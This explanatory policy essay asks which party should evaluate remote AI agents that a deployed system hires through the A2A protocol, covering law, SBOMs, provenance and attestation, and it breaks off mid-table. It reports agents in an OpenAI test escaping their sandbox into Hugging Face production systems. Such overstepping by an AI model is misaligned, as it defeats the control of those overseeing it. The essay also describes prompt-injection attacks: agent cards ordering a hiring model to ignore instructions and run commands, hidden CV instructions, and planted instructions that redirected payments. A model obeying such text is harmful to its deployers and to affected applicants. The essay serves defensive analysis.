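# Who should evaluate the remote agents that a deployed AI system hires

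## How an AI system hires a remote agent, and who could check it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps towards a goal and uses other software to carry them out. Companies that wanted their agents to work together once had to build each connection by hand. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025, gives them a common format. One agent can find another, pass it a task over the internet and collect the result, even if different companies built the two and neither can see how the other works. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it.

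An AI system that a business already uses can therefore hire outside help in the middle of a job. It is not obvious who should assess that help. The hire involves the company that built the hiring system, the company that runs the remote agent, the operator of the directory that lists the agent, and the organisation that uses the hiring system. Each can give reasons why another should do the assessment.

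### The parties in one example

Suppose a recruiter at a staffing firm asks the firm's AI recruiting assistant to pick the ten best of 400 applicants for a job as warehouse supervisor. The assistant can read applications and write emails, but it wasn't built to score applicants. It searches an agent directory, a searchable list of agents that other companies offer, finds an agent that screens candidates, and passes it the work.

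The recruiting assistant is the hiring system, and the staffing firm that uses it is the deployer. The software company that built the assistant is the system developer. It pays another company, the model developer, for access to the language model inside the assistant. The screening agent is the remote agent. It runs on another party's servers, and the hirer cannot inspect its code or model. The company that builds or operates the screening agent is the remote provider. The directory operator runs the directory and decides what it lists. The 400 applicants take no part in these decisions, though the result matters most to them.

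One company often fills two of these roles. A large staffing firm might build its own assistant, making it both deployer and system developer. A model developer might sell a finished assistant, and a directory operator might list its own agents. Microsoft's *Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes a real example, GitHub's "agent finder," which lets the coding assistant GitHub Copilot look up and call agents and tools while it works. GitHub therefore supplies both the hiring system and the search tool. The screening agent may also hire another agent for part of its task. The screening agent's remote provider is then in the same position as the staffing firm, but the staffing firm may not know about the second hire.

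### One hire, step by step

The hiring system first has to find an agent. Under A2A, it can look at a fixed address on the remote provider's website, query a catalogue, or use an address that a developer entered beforehand. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft written for internet standards work, distinguishes discovery before a task begins from discovery during a task, when the agent queries a source because a need has just come up. The recruiting assistant searches during the task. A2A does not define how a directory should work. In June 2026, Google, Microsoft and other companies proposed a format for this called Agentic Resource Discovery, under which registries crawl published catalogues and answer agents' queries much as a search engine does. Heise's *Agentic Resource Discovery* describes the format as a draft, version 0.9.

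The search returns agent cards, which are short machine-readable files in which remote providers describe their agents. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a name, a description, a version number, the network addresses at which the agent takes work, its technical capabilities, the formats it accepts and returns, and a list of skills. A digital signature and the name of the company behind the agent are optional. The card has no standard field for the model the agent runs on, its developer's instructions, or test results. Each skill has a name, a description, keywords and, optionally, example requests. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". Ghumare compares the examples to product copy and, in the second part of the guide, advises developers to treat the whole card as untrusted input.

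The hiring system then has to choose an agent. In *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a security analysis of an earlier version of A2A, Fu, Chen and colleagues trace how Google's own sample program does this. The program fetches the card of every remote agent whose address it has and pastes the contents into the instructions for its language model, below a line telling the model that it is an expert at delegating. The model then picks an agent from these descriptions, without any test results or record of past work in its instructions. Commercial products may work differently, and a developer can write fixed rules for routing tasks instead, but A2A itself provides no better basis for choosing. The text of a card can also influence the model that reads it. Fu and colleagues show a card whose example request contains an order to ignore earlier instructions and run commands on the hirer's machine.

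Before the assistant can send work, it needs credentials, such as a key or an access token. The card lists the kinds that the remote agent accepts, but A2A does not cover how to obtain them. In practice, obtaining them can be the slowest part of a hire. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that when the two agents belong to different companies, somebody must register the hiring system with the other company, exchange a secret and look after it, and must repeat this for each partner and each agent. That person has at least a chance to ask who the other company is. That chance may disappear, because a draft internet standard would let a system identify itself, without registering in advance, by a web address whose owner publishes the matching keys.

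Once it has credentials, the assistant sends a message, which can contain text, files, web links or structured data. Here it contains the job description and 400 applications, with names, addresses and work histories. Encryption protects this data in transit, while contracts and data protection law govern what the remote provider does with it on its own servers. The message has no standard field for naming the skill the assistant wants. As AGNTCY points out, the remote agent infers this from the text of the request. A staffing firm that had tested the agent only on ranking CVs therefore could not use the basic protocol to restrict it to that task.

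The screening agent may answer at once or open a task that the assistant can follow through states such as "working", "completed" and "failed". The agent can pause to ask for more information, or for permission to exceed its authority. The protocol defines how the agent asks for permission but not what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The assistant can ask to cancel the task, but the specification does not guarantee that cancelling will work. When the task is completed, the remote agent returns what A2A calls an artifact, in this case a ranked list of ten names. The assistant receives no account of the tools, the model or the plan behind the list, so it could not tell from the names alone if the agent had dropped every applicant with a gap in employment.

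### How this differs from a fixed tool or an installed skill

AI systems used outside software before they hired agents. Many connect to tools such as databases and predefined functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a shop whose inventory agent reads stock levels through MCP and whose ordering agent uses A2A to deal with suppliers' agents.

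Suppose the software company gives its recruiting assistant a tool that calculates the distance between an applicant's home and the workplace. A developer picked that tool, knows its inputs and expected outputs, and can test it against known distances before release. A request through MCP also names the tool, so an administrator can permit one tool and forbid another. By contrast, no developer picked the screening agent, and it takes open-ended requests in ordinary language that may have no single right answer. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a tool can also run on another company's servers and change without notice. Agentic Resource Discovery covers tools as well as agents, so a system may soon find its tools at run time too.

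An installed skill is different again. On an agent card, a skill is only a description, but developers also use the word for a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that they add to their own system. If the software company installed a package for screening candidates, its engineers could read the files, search the scripts for anything suspicious, run them in isolation and keep the exact version they had checked. They could not fully predict from the instructions how a language model would follow them, but the assistant would use the same files they had checked. With a remote agent, the hirer has no files to read, and the provider can replace the model or rewrite the instructions between tasks. The card has a version number, but Fu and colleagues note that the developer has to change it by hand and that hirers learn of a change only when they fetch the card again.

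### Five things that "evaluate" can mean

People who say that someone should evaluate the screening agent may have quite different work in mind.

One task is to establish which company runs the agent and whether it is the company named on the card. Fu and colleagues describe attackers who copy a genuine card and change little except the address where the work is sent. Checking a certificate or signature helps with this, but a firm can confirm who it is dealing with and still not know how good they are.

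A secure agent protects the data it receives and resists attack. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV for any AI reading it to award full marks. If the screening agent includes that instruction in its output, the instruction may also affect the recruiting assistant. In an August 2025 guide to A2A security, Red Hat noted that the protocol had no specific control against this kind of attack from one agent to another.

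Most buyers would first ask about the quality of the agent's work, meaning whether it picks people who turn out to do the job well and whether it treats applicants alike regardless of sex or age. An agent can be secure and honestly labelled and still do badly on both.

An assessment of dangerous capability covers the serious harm an agent could do, either through misuse or by pursuing its task in ways nobody intended. Even a program that reads CVs may run on a general-purpose model with internet access. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents, told to solve a benchmark, used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened in a test of hacking ability, not an ordinary business deployment, so it is weak evidence about screening agents. It does show why knowing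 that a task sounds harmless is not enough to establish what an agent might do.

The last sense is how the agent behaves in combination with the hiring system. The recruiting assistant might shorten each CV to save money before sending it, often cutting the dates. The screening agent would then treat the missing dates as unemployment and mark the applicant down. Each system could pass a test on its own, because the fault appears only when they work together.

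Each party has different parts of the information needed for these checks. The entries below are inferences from what each party runs or can see in an A2A hire.

| What someone would check | Remote provider | Directory operator | System developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Knows it for certain | Can confirm it before listing | Can make the assistant check certificates and signatures | Knows which companies it has contracts with |
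| Security | Holds the code, settings and logs | Sees what companies submit for listing | Knows the assistant's own defences | Knows how sensitive its data are |
| Quality of work | Has its own test results, if it ran tests | May collect ratings from many hirers | May see results across its customers | Can learn how the people it placed performed |
| Dangerous capability | Knows the agent's tools and permissions, and which model it uses | Little | Little | Little |
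| Behaviour in combination | Knows the remote agent only | Knows neither system closely | Can test the assistant with agents it selects | Sees the two at work on real cases |

The remote provider knows most about four of the five, but it also wants the sale. The company that trained the remote agent's model is another source on dangerous capability. It may have tested the model before release, but it may know nothing about the tools that the remote provider later attached. There may be no direct evidence before the hire of how the two systems behave together, since they may never have exchanged a message.

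### A duty to evaluate and liability for harm

Who should evaluate an agent is a separate question from who should be liable if it does damage. A duty to evaluate requires someone to assess the agent before or during its use, while liability requires someone to answer for harm afterwards, usually by paying money.

Suppose the screening agent marks down older applicants. A company with a duty to evaluate the agent should have tested for this, and if it ran no test, it would be in breach even if the agent had turned out to be fair. Liability alone doesn't require anyone to test, but it may allow a rejected applicant who can prove harm to recover compensation. The law could assign the duty and the liability to different companies, for instance by requiring the remote provider to test while the staffing firm remains liable to applicants.

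Liability and a duty to evaluate affect each other. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for faults first, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may ask what the company tested. Still, liability is a weak substitute for testing here, because an applicant who never hears back is unlikely to learn that a remote agent scored the application. A duty to evaluate can also fail if it falls on a company that cannot see what it has to assess, because that company may do little more than collect paperwork. A contract can shift the cost of harm from the staffing firm to the remote provider, but an indemnity does not by itself let the firm see the agent's code.

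### A choice that no person makes

In the recruiting example, software chooses the screening agent in seconds, between two steps of a job, based on a few descriptions that the sellers wrote. It may pick an agent that nobody at the staffing firm, the software company, the model developer or the directory has ever examined. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* lists what an agent making such a choice needs to know: where a capability is, which one to use, and how to verify that it is safe to connect. Google acknowledged there that no standard way existed to answer those questions across organisations.

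Hires of completely unfamiliar agents are probably still uncommon. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a page from a company that sells website audits, describes agent cards as standard inside large businesses' agent platforms and rare on the open web. In *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, a blogger at dri.es looked for catalogues from the eleven companies listed as contributors to the Agentic Resource Discovery specification. The blogger found only Hugging Face's, whose registry returned only skills that Hugging Face itself hosted. Most hires today therefore probably involve agents that a company has already connected or approved, and the need to arrange credentials holds back many other hires. The companies behind these specifications are working to remove both limits.

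## The case for the developer of the hiring system

The main argument for giving the system developer the duty to evaluate starts from the developer's control over how the system chooses agents. Although nobody at the software company picks the screening agent, its engineers decide, before any hire and for all customers, how the recruiting assistant will pick one.

### Control over the hire

The software company decides whether the assistant can hire remote agents. It could have sold the assistant without a connection to any directory, and the assistant would then have told the recruiter that it cannot score applicants. If the company allows hiring, it chooses which directories the assistant searches, how many results it reads and how its language model is instructed to compare them. It also writes the code that sends out the work, which could send 400 complete applications or remove names,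 addresses and dates of birth first. When the ranked list comes back, the assistant could pass it straight to the recruiter, or it could first check that all ten people applied or submit the same applications in a different order to see if the ranking changes.

The other parties have much less influence over these steps. The remote provider can improve its own agent but cannot stop the assistant from choosing a worse one. The directory operator can remove an agent, but the assistant may search elsewhere. The staffing firm can change only the settings that the software company offers. If the assistant hires an agent because the agent's card contains a hidden order to do so, the fault is in something the software company built and could have tested.

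The assistant chooses which agent to hire, under instructions that its developer wrote. The developer might reply that it supplies a general tool, like a web browser, and that nobody expects a browser company to evaluate every website. But people choose for themselves which websites to visit. The comparison would be better if the assistant only showed the recruiter a list of agents and waited for a decision.

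The software company may control everything about how its assistant hires and still know nothing about how the screening agent ranks warehouse supervisors. The control argument therefore strongly supports a duty to evaluate how the system hires, but gives weaker support to a duty to evaluate every agent it might hire.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also places responsibility on the hiring side, but argues more abstractly, from Promise Theory, a framework for describing how independent parties cooperate. Its basic rule is that no agent can make promises on behalf of another. Burgess uses this rule to derive the "Downstream Principle", which makes the party that receives a service responsible for choosing it, judging it and finding a substitute if it fails.

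Burgess applies the principle to each step of an AI agent's work. The agent sends a request to a language model, which recommends an action such as calling an outside tool. The agent doesn't have to follow the recommendation, so it is responsible if it does. The agent can also refuse the result the tool returns, and Burgess concludes that it is responsible for rejecting deceptive results. On this view, the recruiting assistant should reject a false ranking from the screening agent.

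An AI agent cannot run a testing programme or pay compensation, so a person or company has to take on these responsibilities. Burgess describes the agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer, which suggests that the software company is responsible. However, Burgess assigns "ultimate responsibility" to the agent's owner, who might be the staffing firm, and "final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services to the end user. Burgess also thinks terms and conditions can transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs. The principle therefore supports placing a duty on the staffing firm at least as strongly as it supports placing one on the software company.

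In practice, the assistant can reject a false result only if it can recognise one, which is hard from a bare list of ten names. Burgess reasons from general principles about independent agents, so the paper is not evidence of how a court would decide such a case.

### A precedent in product security law

Supply-chain security offers a firmer precedent. Software companies routinely build products from parts that other people wrote, and the law has begun to require them to check those parts. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (European Union, 2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", so that the components do not compromise the product's security. The Act's introductory recitals suggest that a manufacturer could look for the CE marking, which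 a component's maker uses to indicate that the component meets the Act's requirements. The manufacturer could also check the component's history of security updates, search public databases of known vulnerabilities or run further tests, and should do more when the component is riskier.

The developer of a hiring system could have to check the remote agents it hires while their providers kept duties of their own. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a similar division for open-source components, drawing on guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. A manufacturer that uses such a component does not become responsible for the component's own compliance, but its finished product must comply.

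Most of the Act, including Article 13(5), does not apply until 11 December 2027. The exceptions are the rules on notifying the bodies that assess conformity, which have applied since 11 June 2026, and the requirement that manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, which has applied since 11 September 2026.

Even then, the Act may not cover the recruiting assistant if recruiters open it only in a browser. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the Commission's guidance distinguishes software that users install from software they reach over the internet. An app on the recruiter's phone is covered, but a web application opened only in a browser is covered only if it supports the functions of a covered product.

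If the recruiter does install it, the Act would treat the screening agent as part of the product if the agent counted as "remote data processing". SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from a security consultancy, lists three conditions for this. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the software or been responsible for its development. The screening agent plainly meets the first condition. It may meet the second, although the assistant could perhaps hire a different agent. It fails the third, because an unrelated company built it. A remote agent would normally count only if the software company had built or commissioned it.

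A remote agent might still count as a "component", which the Act defines as "software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system". The definition arguably fits because a provider that publishes an agent card invites other systems to connect to its agent. The Commission's guidance gives this reading some support. According to SCHUTZWERK, a manufacturer that relies on another company's general storage service must assess it like any component, in proportion to the risk, even though the service is not remote data processing. By the same reasoning, a software company that connects its assistant to a named screening agent before release should check that agent.

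An agent that the assistant finds during a task is a harder case. The recitals describe due diligence on components that manufacturers integrate "during the design and development phase", and the assistant finds this agent long afterwards. But the software company built in the ability to hire agents during that phase, so one could argue that the duty should extend to whatever the assistant later connects to. The wording does not settle the question. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves the Act's relationship with the EU AI Act to possible later guidance.

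Even if an agent hired at run time did not count as a component, the software company would still have to assess the risk of hiring it, because the Act requires manufacturers to assess their products' security risks, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. An assistant designed to contact unfamiliar agents will foreseeably contact some malicious ones. Orrick notes that a manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose if the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately. SCHUTZWERK adds that a manufacturer cannot use a vague disclaimer to pass an unresolved design problem to the customer. Instructing staffing firms in the manual to hire only trustworthy agents would therefore be a poor substitute for building a control into the assistant.

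All of this concerns cybersecurity. Nothing in Article 13(5) would make the software company check whether the screening agent treats older applicants fairly.

### Counting hireable agents in capability tests

Hiring also changes what a system can do. The recruiting assistant cannot score applicants on its own, but with a directory it can return a ranked list. Similarly, a system that cannot write software for breaking into a network might find an agent that can. It might also divide the job among several agents, none of which sees enough of the plan to refuse.

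A developer that assesses its system without any agents to hire, then sells it with access to thousands, has not tested the system its customers use. The developer could instead give the system a private copy of a directory, cut off from the internet, containing a few strong agents with skills relevant to the harm being assessed. This would estimate what the system could do with good help. The estimate would go out of date when better agents appeared, even if nobody had changed the hiring system, so the developer would need to repeat the test between releases.

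One objection is that a person could hire the same agents directly. If a criminal can search the directory and find an agent that breaks into networks, the hiring system adds little. This objection is good when the person knows what to ask for and the remote agent would accept the whole request. It is weaker when the hiring system plans the work, finds the sellers and combines their results, because the person may be unable to do those things alone. A useful test would compare what people achieve using only the directory with what they achieve using the hiring system. If the difference is small, the capability argument adds little to the developer's responsibility.

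### The model developer's share

The software company depends on the model developer for the language model that makes the choice. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet (2025) argues that model developers, system developers and deployers should share responsibility according to their expertise, resources and information. To identify risks, for example, model developers would map the broad ways harm could arise. Companies further along the chain would work on more specific scenarios, and deployers might only have to fill in a form.

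Staes-Polet assigns model developers a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise. The talk is about AI agents in general, but the reasoning applies well to some faults in hiring. A model might obey orders hidden in an agent card, reveal private data to any agent that asks, or pass on a harmful task in harmless-looking pieces. Many products may run on the same model, so its developer can look for these faults once for all of them. A small software company may not have the staff to do this well.

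The model developer cannot test everything, however. It may not know that the software company has connected its model to a recruitment directory, given it 400 applications and left out any check on the results. The system developer makes those decisions, so it should test them. The EU AI Act also gives the two companies separate duties. If one company both trains the model and sells the finished assistant, it would have to run both sets of tests.

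### How well AI systems choose among agents

A developer might prefer to leave the vetting to the hiring system, which could read the cards, question the candidates and reject the bad ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models make such choices. The researchers, nearly all at Microsoft, simulated a market in which assistant agents bought things for customers and service agents sold them for businesses. One version had Mexican restaurants and another had contractors. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300.

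Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistant searched the listings, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

V is what the order was worth to the customer, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $12 on average, a customer who paid $12 gained $12 if the meal met every requirement, but lost $12 if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating they had asked for. The researchers added up all customers' gains and repeated each experiment five times.

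When the researchers gave the assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. The models did less well when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made their choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 reduced the total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

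The models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A remote provider could win work from a system like this by replying quickly, even if a slower competitor would do the work better.

Bansal and colleagues then planted misleading text in some of the businesses' descriptions, which resemble agent cards. Some descriptions claimed fake awards or quoted invented reviews. Others warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants or included false system instructions to choose the business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. The false instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models with openly available weights, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, to send all of their payments to the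 manipulative business. Fake credentials and invented popularity also won extra payments from the two smaller models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model at resisting manipulation but one of the worst at waiting to compare offers. A developer that tested only for security would have approved it and missed this weakness.

These percentages are weak evidence about current products. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones may choose much better. The task was also easier to judge than most hires, because checking whether a restaurant has outdoor seating is simple, while it may take months to discover whether a warehouse supervisor was a good choice. The agents also didn't learn from earlier purchases, as real ones might. The effect of the settings is more useful evidence, because a system developer decides how many search results the model receives and can make the system wait for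 several offers before comparing them. Bansal and colleagues call for systematic evaluation before real-world use and suggest that people stay involved in high-stakes transactions.

Ordinary code can do some of the vetting without relying on the model's judgement. It can check a signature, ask the body that issued a certificate whether it is genuine, or refuse any company that is not on an approved list. The rest of the vetting depends on the model's judgement, which somebody has to evaluate. The software company is in the best position to do so because it chose the model and wrote its instructions.

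### Testing against a directory that keeps changing

No developer can test every agent in an open directory. New agents can appear at any time, and an agent that passed a test can change an hour later. A strict duty to test every agent in advance would, in practice, prevent a system from hiring agents it finds at run time.

The developer can, however, test how its system chooses. Suppose the software company sets up a private directory of 50 screening agents and makes 20 of them bad. Some copy another company's card, some claim a fairness certificate that does not exist, some hide instructions in their descriptions, and one drops every applicant with a gap in employment. The company runs the assistant several hundred times and records how often it hires a bad agent, what data it sends, and whether it notices anything wrong with the results. Because the company built the bad agents, it knows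 which choices were mistakes, whereas in a live directory it often would not. It can repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions. Bansal and colleagues have released their simulated market as open-source software, which a developer could use as a starting point.

Such a test covers only the faults that somebody thought to include. It also can reveal little about an agent that presents itself well but works badly. A screening agent that marks down older applicants could have the same card as a fair one and answer questions just as politely. Someone would have to test the agent's work to find the difference.

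The developer can reduce this remaining risk by restricting what the system may hire. It could limit the system to agents it has tested itself, or to remote providers with which it has a contract. It could also require the recruiter's approval before any personal data leaves the firm. However, a system limited to a list of twenty approved agents loses much of the benefit of an open directory, and a new seller with a better agent may struggle to get onto the list. The limits still seem justified for recruitment, since a bad choice of agent can lose someone a job. A developer could reasonably allow more freedom for a task such as translating a lunch menu.

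Restrictions work only while they stay in place. If the software company lets customers add their own directories, the staffing firm might connect one the company has never seen, or switch off the approval step to save time. The staffing firm would then have made the decision that mattered most, and under the control argument it would have much of the duty to evaluate the agents its assistant hires. The software company would still have to justify offering those options.

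## The case for the provider of the remote agent

The software company can test how its assistant chooses agents, but it cannot examine an agent's internal workings the way the remote provider can. The provider's engineers wrote the screening agent's instructions, picked its model and connected its tools, and they have the logs of its past jobs. If the agent drops every applicant with a gap in employment, they can find the step where this happens, correct it and run the same applications again. They also know in advance about changes that a hirer may never notice, so they can repeat their tests before releasing a new version.

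One evaluation could also serve every hirer. Suppose a thorough test for age and sex bias costs $20,000 and 300 staffing firms use the agent. The firms would spend $6 million in total if each ran the test, but about $67 each if the remote provider ran it once and spread the cost among them. A firm with a single vacancy would never spend $20,000 on checking an agent, so without the remote provider's test, the agent would often go untested.

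Even the remote agent's provider cannot inspect everything the agent relies on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a study of 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all of them ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A provider that rents one of these models can test the model's answers but cannot inspect how its developer trained it. The provider also cannot look inside any other agent that its own agent hires.

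### Parts lists

Buyers of ordinary software rarely see the source code either, so suppliers have developed ways to vouch for what they sell. One is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners updated their SBOM guidance in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers each component's name, version, producer and licence, along with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If information is missing, whoever writes the SBOM should state whether it is unknown or withheld.

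The list is most useful when somebody discovers a new flaw. Suppose researchers find that a common program for reading PDF files has a flaw that lets attackers take over a computer. A company with SBOMs for its software can quickly search them to learn which products contain the program. Without them, it would have to ask every supplier.

A remote agent needs a longer list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI system's SBOM. They include the models and their known limitations, the training datasets, the outside services that the system uses, what happens to users' data, and the defences against hidden instructions. For the screening agent, such a list might show that it sends applicants' postcodes to a mapping service and that the remote provider keeps their CVs to improve its product. A staffing firm would want to know both before sending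 400 applications.

The list would still not describe how the agent behaves. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group included no element for the instructions that a developer writes for the model, so two screening agents could have identical lists even if one is instructed to reject anyone who has been out of work for a year. The guidance's performance measures cover matters such as uptime and response time, not whether the agent picks good supervisors. The group considered an element for the system's level of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a hijacked agent could do, but decided against listing it separately. It acknowledges that an SBOM is not enough by itself even for cybersecurity.

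The method is also harder to apply to remote agents, because each list describes only one version. CISA warns that online services change so often that sending a new list each time could overwhelm both supplier and customer. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it, but the author may have left something out.

### Records of how software was built

A supplier can also provide build provenance, a record of who built a program, from what source code and by what process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades these records and the systems that produce them. According to SLSA's *Build*, the requirements rise in three steps above a level with none:

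| Level | What the supplier needs | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how it built the program, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version; the record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, for instance by an employee or someone with a stolen password |

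An equivalent record for a remote agent would link the version now taking work to specific code, instructions, tool settings and a model version. The remote provider could then show that today's screening agent is the one it tested last month, which would help address unannounced changes.

But a hirer could not check this record as a software customer can, by comparing the hash of the program it received with the one in the record. The staffing firm receives no program, so it has to trust that the remote provider is running the version described. Some processors can produce signed evidence of the software running on them, which would reduce the need for trust in the remote provider's own code, but not in a model that it rents from another company.

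Provenance also doesn't show whether the software is good. A company could build a screening agent at Level 3, with every step signed and protected, and the agent could still give older applicants lower scores.

### The US federal attestation scheme

An attestation is a supplier's signed statement about its product or how it made the product. The US government adopted attestations for the software it buys. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the management of federal agencies, issued the policy on 14 September 2022, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestations and Artifacts (RSAA) User Guide*. The standard form, CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), followed on 11 March 2024. It drew on a framework of secure development practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

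Suppliers had reason to take the signature seriously. As Industrial Cyber's *US launches secure software development attestation form to enhance federal cybersecurity* explains, the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign. A supplier could submit a third-party assessment instead. A supplier that refused risked losing the government's business, and CISA's *Self Attestation Common Form* (2024) warned that wilfully giving false information might be a crime. The scheme also covered online services that change continuously, as remote agents do.

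The government ended this requirement on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded the 2022 policy and a companion memorandum from 2023. Vought, the director of OMB, called the processes they imposed "unproven and burdensome" and objected that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and did not address insecure hardware.

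Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that require a supplier to produce a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, Vought specifies that the SBOM should describe the live system that customers use. Each agency must now choose its own checks, and its head is ultimately responsible for the security of the software on its network. The US government has therefore shifted some of the work from sellers, who made a common statement, to buyers, who each decide separately.

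The withdrawal is weak evidence that attestation fails. The memorandum contains no figures on what the scheme cost or whether it improved security. CISA had estimated that a proposed version of the form would take about 3.3 hours to complete, according to JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers*, although adopting the practices could take a company much longer. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner disputes that the requirement was especially burdensome. Lipner directs SAFECode, an industry group for software security, and SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. Companies with mature security programmes would find the form easier than a small supplier.

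A useful attestation for a remote agent would have to cover results as well as methods. An executive might state that the company had given version 4.2 of the screening agent 5,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's age, and report how often the agent ranked the younger applicant higher. The company could also promise to tell hirers when the statement stopped being true. Earlier versions of the federal form contained a similar promise, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. A statement modelled on the federal form would confirm that the engineers had followed secure practices, such as scanning their code for vulnerabilities, but not that the agent could tell a good warehouse supervisor from a bad one.

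Even the better statement would depend on the tests the company chose. A test with pairs of CVs could miss an agent that treats both sexes alike but does a bad job of ranking candidates.

### What agent developers disclose now

Providers already have the information needed to publish such results, but few of them do. Staufer and colleagues recorded what was publicly known about 30 agents at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card, a document reporting safety and evaluation results, that covered the agent rather than just the underlying model. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They found documented third-party testing for three agents and no information about it for 23, and the other four fit neither group.

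The researchers chose the 30 agents from 95 candidates they had collected with AI research tools. They selected agents that could plan and act with limited supervision, were publicly available and could do general tasks with little setup. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for instance by attracting at least 10,000 searches or being worth at least $1 billion. The 30 include 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

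Specialised screening agents and most small companies' products would not have qualified, so we cannot use the figures to estimate what share of the agents in a directory lack safety documents. A small company might publish less because it has fewer staff, or more because it is unknown. But these were among the best-known agents in the world, and it is discouraging that so few had published results when many of their developers could afford to test them.

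Missing documents do not show that the companies ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents themselves. They wrote "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist, and "none found" when they found nothing but could not confirm this. A company may also show its results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four gave substantive comments.

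For a hire at run time, however, an unpublished test is little better than no test, because a recruiting assistant that finds the screening agent between two steps of a job cannot sign a confidentiality agreement and wait for a report. The problem may be worst for the products most relevant to such hires. Only six of the 30 agents supported A2A, all of them business platforms. Business platforms also had the most gaps, with no public information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

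The same companies disclosed more about compliance and capabilities. They documented some compliance standard for all but five of the agents, often one for information security, and reported scores on capability tests for nine. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a predecessor to the study, had already found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety. Staufer explains in Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* that many developers document the language model but disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent they built on it. Safety information about the agent itself matters because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, depending on its instructions, tools and permissions.

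A legal duty on remote providers to publish results could change this. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. But a company that has to publish results still has a reason to make them look good.

### Why buyers might not believe the seller

The provider of a remote agent earns money when somebody hires the agent, so it gains by overstating the agent's quality. If hirers cannot check the provider's claims, honest providers may suffer too. George Akerlof described this problem in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), with used cars as his main example. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer prices too low for the owners of good cars, who leave the market.

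Suppose equal numbers of remote providers offer good, middling and bad screening agents. For each job, the agents have the following values and costs:

| Agent | Worth to the hirer | Cost to the remote provider | Share of jobs it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
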